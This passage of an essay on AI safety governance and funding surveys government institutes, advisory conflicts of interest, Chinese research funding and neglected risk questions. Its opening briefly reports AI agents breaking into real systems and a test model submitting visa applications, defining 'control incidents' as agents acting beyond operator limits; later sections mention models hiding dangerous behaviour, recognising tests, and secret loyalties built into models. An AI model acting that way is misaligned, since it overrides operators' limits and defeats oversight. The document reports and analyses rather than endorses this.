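The first two areas match CAISI's 2025 remit. Control is the important addition, and it was right to add it after a summer in which AI agents from several companies broke into real systems. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The same month, NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions nobody instructed and breach their operator's limits.

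Who writes the assessments is a bigger concern than which topics they cover. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) names 13 members. R&D World counts seven heads or co-founders of technology companies among them, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sergey Brin of Google, which build advanced AI models, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them. Two more are technology investors, and only one is an academic. The Health Effects Institute does not let its main funders' employees award its grants, but the White House has asked some of the AI industry's leaders to assess their own industry's risks.

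These people know the technology well, and the council can consult others. The Force itself plans to hear from consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Members also have different interests, since a company that lags in AI may welcome strict rules for the leaders. If self-interest affects the report, it should show most under "accountability", where recommendations could cost the members' own companies much more than recommendations about hostile hackers would.

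Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting advanced models before their release. Only companies that may choose to take part will know the details. A Semafor column suggests that the framework's real purpose is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do, including in cyberattack and defence. That would be a good reason for secrecy. But outsiders can't see which dangers the framework includes, or notice if a later president removes one.

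### China

Governments' official lists of AI risks can differ widely, even for the same technology. Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a 2024 technical standard lists breaches of those values first among 31 risks. American officials counted some of that political conformity as a danger in Chinese models. The Chinese standard also covers discrimination, which the British institute dropped a year later.

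Research on more extreme dangers is growing. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI for April 2026, up nearly 60% from around 36 for June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The difference between two single months can reflect conference deadlines as much as growth. Concordia also identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored about one paper in ten.

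Little is known about who pays for AI safety work in China. Chinese universities depend heavily on public money, and the Shanghai government backs Shanghai AI Lab, so the state probably pays for much of it directly or indirectly. Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers have "basically no money". Chinese charities and Red Cross bodies received donations of 151 billion yuan in 2023, and 14.6 billion yuan of that went to scientific research, but the figures do not separate out AI safety.

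The law also makes outside funding difficult. A foreign nonprofit must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects must go through the partner's bank account. Since 2023 China's charity law has included a provision that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. A Chinese researcher whose question the state dislikes therefore has fewer other sources of funding than an American or British researcher. The growth in papers suggests that the state tolerates work on extreme risks and may want it, but it doesn't show which questions researchers avoided because they thought it safer.

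### Are governments entitled to choose?

An elected government has a good claim to set research priorities. Labour and Trump had both recently won elections, public money is limited, and dropping a topic does not falsify any finding about it. Voters can remove a government whose priorities they dislike, which they cannot do with Good Ventures or OpenAI. The same argument applied to Biden's emphasis on discrimination. The British decision is easy to defend by this standard, because the government said openly what it was dropping and other bodies could still study it.

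The defence is weaker for the risk framework, because organisations use it to learn what can go wrong, whereas they use a list of research priorities to learn what a government will fund. An organisation that follows a framework with no mention of misinformation may never check for it, even though the government has produced no evidence that the risk is small. The instruction to delete references to misinformation is therefore closer to changing a conclusion about risk than to choosing what to study. The harm is limited because the framework is voluntary and companies can use older versions or other guides.

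Elections also don't help much when voters cannot see what a government has chosen. Voters could read the Action Plan and object to it, but they cannot judge a secret vetting framework or a test report that officials held back. Some of this secrecy is justified. Legislators with security clearance already examine intelligence work that the public cannot see, and they could do the same for AI tests, as long as members of the opposition had access too.

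### Work that companies had little reason to buy

Government money has also paid for research that AI companies had little reason to fund. The best example is a set of experiments on political persuasion that researchers at the British institute and several universities published in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to one of 19 AI models about political issues. Extra training and different instructions made the models considerably more persuasive, but the changes that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

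Showing publicly that chatbots become more persuasive as they become less truthful would not help any company sell them, though at least one company, Google DeepMind, has run tests for manipulation. The study came out ten months after ministers said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech, so the new remit did not prevent politically sensitive work.

The institute has also paid for work whose benefits are too widely spread for any one company to capture. In October 2024 it offered up to £200,000 each to about 20 projects on protecting society from dangers such as deepfakes and AI failures in finance or health care. It also lets any laboratory use its testing software, Inspect, for free. In the United States, the National Science Foundation put $9m into a shared computing service that lets academics examine the inner workings of large AI models. Companies rarely allow this with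 their own models.

Not all public spending on AI safety fills a gap in this way. In July 2025 the British institute launched a £15m fund for alignment research, with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among its partners. Companies already do a great deal of alignment research, so public money may add less there. But it lets academics choose approaches that no company has picked and publish without a company's permission.

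## Which AI risk questions too few funders want answered

Governments sometimes fund research on questions that companies have little reason to pay to answer, as Britain did with its experiments on political persuasion. Other questions may have no willing funder. Finding them requires identifying the risks that get little attention, then working out whether a lack of willing funders is the reason.

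### Measures of neglect

The broadest measure comes from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a review of published lists of AI risks. Its 74 documents came from a screening of nearly 8,000 records and later suggestions from experts. They list 1,725 risks, most of which fit into 24 types. The average document covered only eight types. Just 3% of documents covered the welfare and rights of AI systems, and 7% covered dangers from several AI systems interacting.

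About 62% of the listed risks arise after an AI system's release and 13% before it. AI companies' research concentrates on the period before release, but this does not prove a mismatch, because companies may test before release for dangers that would appear only afterwards.

The same research group has measured which risks appear in laws, regulations and standards. In a pilot with CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, it compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. As of March 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* extends this to more than 1,000 documents. The best-covered risks include security flaws, privacy and lack of transparency. The initiative lists five risks that the fewest documents cover: AI welfare,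 interacting AI systems, the devaluation of human work, centralization of power, and environmental harm.

Most of these documents are American government proposals, and the language model tended to count a risk as covered when a document only used governance vocabulary. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a smaller exercise with a similar result, scored 21 laws, frameworks and similar instruments on 29 risks, from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (addressed, with enforcement). The average was 0.64, and economic and societal risks scored close to zero. But these are one person's scores and easy to dispute, and a risk that laws don't address may still attract plenty of research.

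Counts like these can only show neglect in categories that somebody has already named. The repository's 24 types do not include a crash in AI share prices or the cost of pausing AI development.

### What experts want studied

Experts' priorities can show whether a neglected risk is also important. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about the repository's 24 risks in a three-round Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts estimated how severe each risk in their own field would be by 2030, and each chose the three risks from any field that worried them most.

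The experts gave the centralization of power an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100bn in losses, if nobody takes new precautions. Power centralization was also their second most common top worry, chosen by 23.5%, after weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence, ranked eighth as a worry but 20th for severity.

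The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis. The study also rates how vulnerable each industry is, which a bank would find useful, and its panel included risk managers from financial companies. The bank's involvement may have slightly influenced which questions the study asked, though nothing suggests that it changed the answers.

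An earlier survey asked about research topics instead of risks. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical topics from 1 to 5 for importance and for how much $10m could achieve in two years. They ranked the topics by the product of the two average ratings. Six of the top ten concerned tests for dangerous abilities. The top topic, forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow, scored 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25).

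Only 53 researchers took part in the survey, and the top-ranked topic's score is based on three ratings of its importance and four of what the money could achieve. O'Brien and colleagues mostly invited people who had published on the listed topics, so many may have been rating their own field. They also deliberately left out governance and social questions, so the survey could not have revealed a shortage of work on power or dependence.

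*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is an agenda by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes. It calls for real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health, with gradual release as in clinical trials. It describes the science on AI-made images of child sexual abuse as "comparatively mature" and identifies the main difficulty as getting companies to adopt common standards.

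### From little coverage to weak demand

Researchers may avoid a question because it is too hard, too secret or not very important, so little coverage does not show that the question is under-demanded (worth answering for society, but not for any funder able to pay). According to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, another possible explanation for the pattern in laws is that cyberattacks fit existing security rules and have a clear owner, while bias, job losses and concentrated power do not.

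There may also be too few grantmakers to handle the rapid growth in AI safety funding. *AI safety funder bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's grants at $400m in 2025 and forecasts about $1bn in 2026. It forecasts that grants will rise from $60m to $350m at Longview Philanthropy and from nothing to $250m at the OpenAI Foundation. Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world choose AI safety grants.

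*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from inside Coefficient Giving, reports that "many critical gaps remain that we haven't gotten good applications for". Favaloro, who made technical grants there when it was still Open Philanthropy, was also surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. If a funder offers money for a topic and nobody suitable applies, the topic lacks researchers rather than funders interested in it. However, researchers may also decide not to apply because they expect the funder to dislike their question.

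Asking the same questions about each candidate can help separate these explanations: who would gain from the answer, who could pay for it and what they might lose, what work already exists, and whether difficulty, secrecy or low importance better explains the gap.

### Harm from released AI products

Hospitals and banks would gain from knowing how often AI gives patients or customers harmful advice, because they can be liable for the damage. They have their own money and records, so they can study the question without an AI company's help. Strauss and colleagues found few papers on medicine or finance, but their count leaves out most work by medical researchers and any research that hospitals and banks don't publish. The argument that too few funders want an answer is stronger for the advice general chatbots give people at home about an illness or their savings, since no hospital or bank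 sees those conversations.

Emotional dependence is a stronger candidate. Users and their families would gain most from the answer, but they cannot commission a trial. The company has the records, but proof of dependence could lead to lawsuits and the loss of some of its most devoted customers. A public health agency could pay, but it would need either the company's data or its own group of volunteers.

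At least one company has helped study whether chatbots make people lonelier or more dependent. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. Those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to report more loneliness and dependence. But the researchers did not control how much people used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Four weeks is also too short to detect a slow harm.

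Low importance could explain part of the gap, since experts ranked overreliance 20th of 24 for severity. But the severity scale may measure sudden disasters better than a gradual loss of friendships. Saeri and colleagues suggest that overreliance ranked higher as a worry than for severity either because the scale missed something or because experts overrate dangers outside their own field.

### Concentration of power

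An AI company might use its models to dominate an economy or a state, and a government might use AI to dominate its own citizens. Everyone outside the winning group would benefit from early warning. But if companies or governments funded this research, they would be paying to study their own possible abuses, so philanthropies are the most likely funders.

Experts ranked the centralization of power among their top worries, but few governance documents covered it, so low importance is a poor explanation for the neglect. However, the category also includes unfair sharing of AI's benefits, so some experts may have been thinking of inequality rather than a coup.

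The general question of how a small group could use AI to seize power fails the test because it did find support. In April 2025 Forethought, a research nonprofit, published a report on it by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. They described three dangers: leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, insiders could build secret loyalties into AI models that other people use, and a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. Open Philanthropy, Davidson's former employer, had helped build the expertise behind the report.

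Research on particular organisations may still be neglected. To check whether a company has trained its models to favour its own leaders, investigators would need its training records and access to its staff, which a foundation cannot buy without the company's consent. A government could demand both, but would be less willing to have its own plans inspected. Opposition legislators and official auditors have more reason to inspect those plans, though a hostile majority can cut their budgets, as happened to the Office of Technology Assessment.

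### A fall in AI share prices

Economists already study what a crash in AI-related shares would do to the economy. In October 2025, the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund both warned that the prices of these shares could fall sharply. Watching for such dangers is part of their job, and they do not depend on selling AI, so this is not a question that too few funders want answered.

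Less is publicly known about how a crash would affect AI risk research. Suppose a foundation has $10bn, holds 70% of it in AI company shares and spends 5% of its assets each year. If those shares lose 60% of their value, the foundation's assets fall to $5.8bn and its yearly spending falls from $500m to $290m. AI companies might cut their own safety research at the same time. A crash could also slow AI development, which would give the remaining researchers more time to work.

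Grantees would benefit from an estimate because they could save money or look for donors with other sources of wealth. A foundation could easily calculate one privately, but publishing it would reveal the foundation's investments and might unsettle grantees. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization more than doubled the money it directs from donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200m, and is preparing for even larger growth in 2027 and 2028. More donors will protect grantees from a crash only if those donors did not also get rich from AI.

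Low importance could reasonably explain part of this gap. If Anthropic's shares fell 60% from $83, the gifts pledged from them would still be worth about $100bn. That is many times what philanthropies now spend on AI safety, though much of the money is not firmly committed.

### A pause in development

Legislators considering a pause in advanced AI development would want to know how much growth and medical progress would be lost, and how much the pause would reduce the chance of a disaster. If a disaster would be 50 times as bad as a year's delay, a one-year pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than two percentage points. Better estimates of either the losses or the reduction in risk could therefore change the decision.

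Most potential funders of research on an AI pause would lose from one of the possible findings. AI companies would suffer if a pause looked cheap and effective, and campaigners for a pause would suffer if it looked useless. A government might worry that a favourable study would add to pressure for a pause that rival governments would ignore. Each side has a reason to pay for a study it expects to support its position, like the owners in Hirshleifer's horse race, but less reason to pay for a neutral one.

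The economist Charles Jones has modelled how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. Arbel's *Instead of Nationalizing AI, Give the Government a Pause Button* argues that governments should have the power to order a pause. Donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz have supported slowing AI development despite their stakes in Anthropic, so at least some potential funders seem willing to hear that a pause would help.

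This gap exists more because the question is hard than because few funders want it answered. The effect of a pause depends on whether other countries join, whether safety researchers can make progress without newer models, and how fast companies catch up afterwards. Nobody has observed such a pause. But researchers could study parts of the question now, for example by checking how many past safety findings depended on having the newest model at the time.

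### Whether safety tests and grants work

Regulators and the public would benefit from knowing if safety tests revealed little about real danger, but that finding would hurt the AI companies that rely on the tests to justify releases and the evaluators who run them. Even so, funders have paid to improve the tests. O'Brien and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy gave $25m for more realistic tests of AI agents. In 2025 it also invited proposals for $40m in funding across 21 topics, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour.

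Companies may still be less keen to have some questions about testing answered. O'Brien and colleagues note that developers can have an incentive to understate what a model can do to meet regulatory standards, so they may invest too little in finding hidden abilities. But Anthropic has done some of this work, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which company staff helped write, also calls for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Funders evidently want better tests, so this is mostly a poor example of a question too few of them want answered.

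O'Brien and colleagues conclude that tests for dangerous AI abilities get too little money for their importance. But *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, by a small grantmaker, calls testing "massively overinvested", because tests can warn of a misaligned superintelligence but cannot fix it. Comparing models' test results before release with their record afterwards would help show how reliable the warnings are.

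There is less evidence on whether grants work. Donors and the public would gain from a reliable answer, but the foundations that could pay for it would risk learning that they had wasted money. Most of the evidence comes from grantmakers themselves. For example, Hazell, who has worked at Coefficient Giving, says it and similar funders have a strong record of starting useful organisations and careers that would not otherwise have existed.

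Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* argues that a few successes can prove the value of its grants programme. That can be true if one success is worth more than everything the programme spent. Its first example is Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 in 2023 and later merged with another organisation, which received $160m from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's grant shows that another funder was impressed, but not that either grant made AI safer or that Timaeus would have failed without Manifund.

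A more careful approach is to forecast what a grant will change before making it. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* compares forecasts for 18 proposals open in July 2026 under no donation, a partial donation and full funding. The forecasts concern specific events, such as a member of parliament signing a campaign statement or an AI company documenting its use of a group's testing tools. The no-donation forecasts help isolate the effect of the money. The method leaves out projects without such clear outcomes, and a signature does not itself make an AI system safer.

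Funders could also choose among borderline applications at random and compare the winners with the losers years later, but small numbers would make the results hard to interpret. If 12 of 20 winners were still doing useful safety research after five years, against 8 of 20 losers, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. A shortage of grantmakers is another innocent explanation for the lack of such studies, because people who are struggling to give away $1bn have little time to study their old grants. Self-interest probably contributes too, but this evidence doesn't show how much.

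### The moral status of AI systems

If AI systems have experiences or interests that matter morally, they would gain the most from research showing this, but they have no money to fund it. People would also gain, because they could avoid mistreating AI systems or making sacrifices for machines that feel nothing. AI companies could lose if the research found that AI systems matter morally.

Harm to AI systems is little covered and also hard to measure. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about it, but their scale had no entry for it. The experts had to adapt the entry for human rights, which they found difficult, so the researchers left harm to AI systems out of their main rankings.

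Longview Philanthropy, Anthropic and others paid for work on AI consciousness after Good Ventures withdrew, so the question is not a case of weak demand. The more likely obstacle now is that researchers have no agreed test for whether a machine has experiences. Independent funding may also be too scarce, since Anthropic has a stake in the answer. Some governments may not wait for research. Alexander's *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* reports that several American states have moved to bar AI systems from legal status and to reject the possibility that they are conscious.

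### Help for trained biologists

Singh's *We're Failing to Evaluate How Biologists Could Misuse AI* says that most studies of whether AI could help people misuse biology look at novices, and argues that experts with AI assistance could be far more dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also singles out novices in its aims, although its call for studies of how much AI helps a would-be attacker is broader.

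Governments would gain from knowing how much AI helps trained people, and could pay to find out. AI companies have mixed interests, because evidence that a model greatly helps biologists would attract pharmaceutical customers but could also justify restricting how those customers use it.

The wider subject does attract interest. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons ranked second of all topics, although only three people rated them. Researchers may focus on novices for practical reasons. Novices are easier to recruit than experts, and there are far more of them, so help for novices could add many more possible attackers than help for experts would. Governments may also have studied experts in secret and would have good reason not to publish the results.

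### Ranking the candidates

No source ranks these questions by how likely it is that weak demand explains the gap, so the order below is the author's inference. The last column shows what supports it.

| Rank | Question | Case for weak demand | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emotional dependence on chatbots | Moderate: companies hold the data and could lose customers | Inference, supported by paper counts and the Singapore agenda |
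| 2 | Power held by a particular AI company or government | Moderate: those who control access would be the subject of the study | Inference, supported by document counts and expert concern |
| 3 | Whether safety grants reduce risk | Fairly weak: funders judge themselves, but they also lack staff and large samples | Inference from funders' own accounts |
| 4 | What a pause would cost and achieve | Weak: interests conflict, but the question is very hard | Inference only |
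| 5 | What a fall in AI shares would do to safety funding | Weak: foundations can find out privately | Inference only |
| 6 | Help for trained biologists | Weak: cost and secrecy could explain the gap | Inference, with one article reporting the gap |
| 7 | Harm in health care and finance | Weak: hospitals and banks can pay | Inference; the paper counts miss much medical research |
| Fails | AI-enabled coups in general; moral status; a crash's effect on the economy; whether safety tests work | Funders or public bodies have supported work on each | Recorded programmes, grants and publications |
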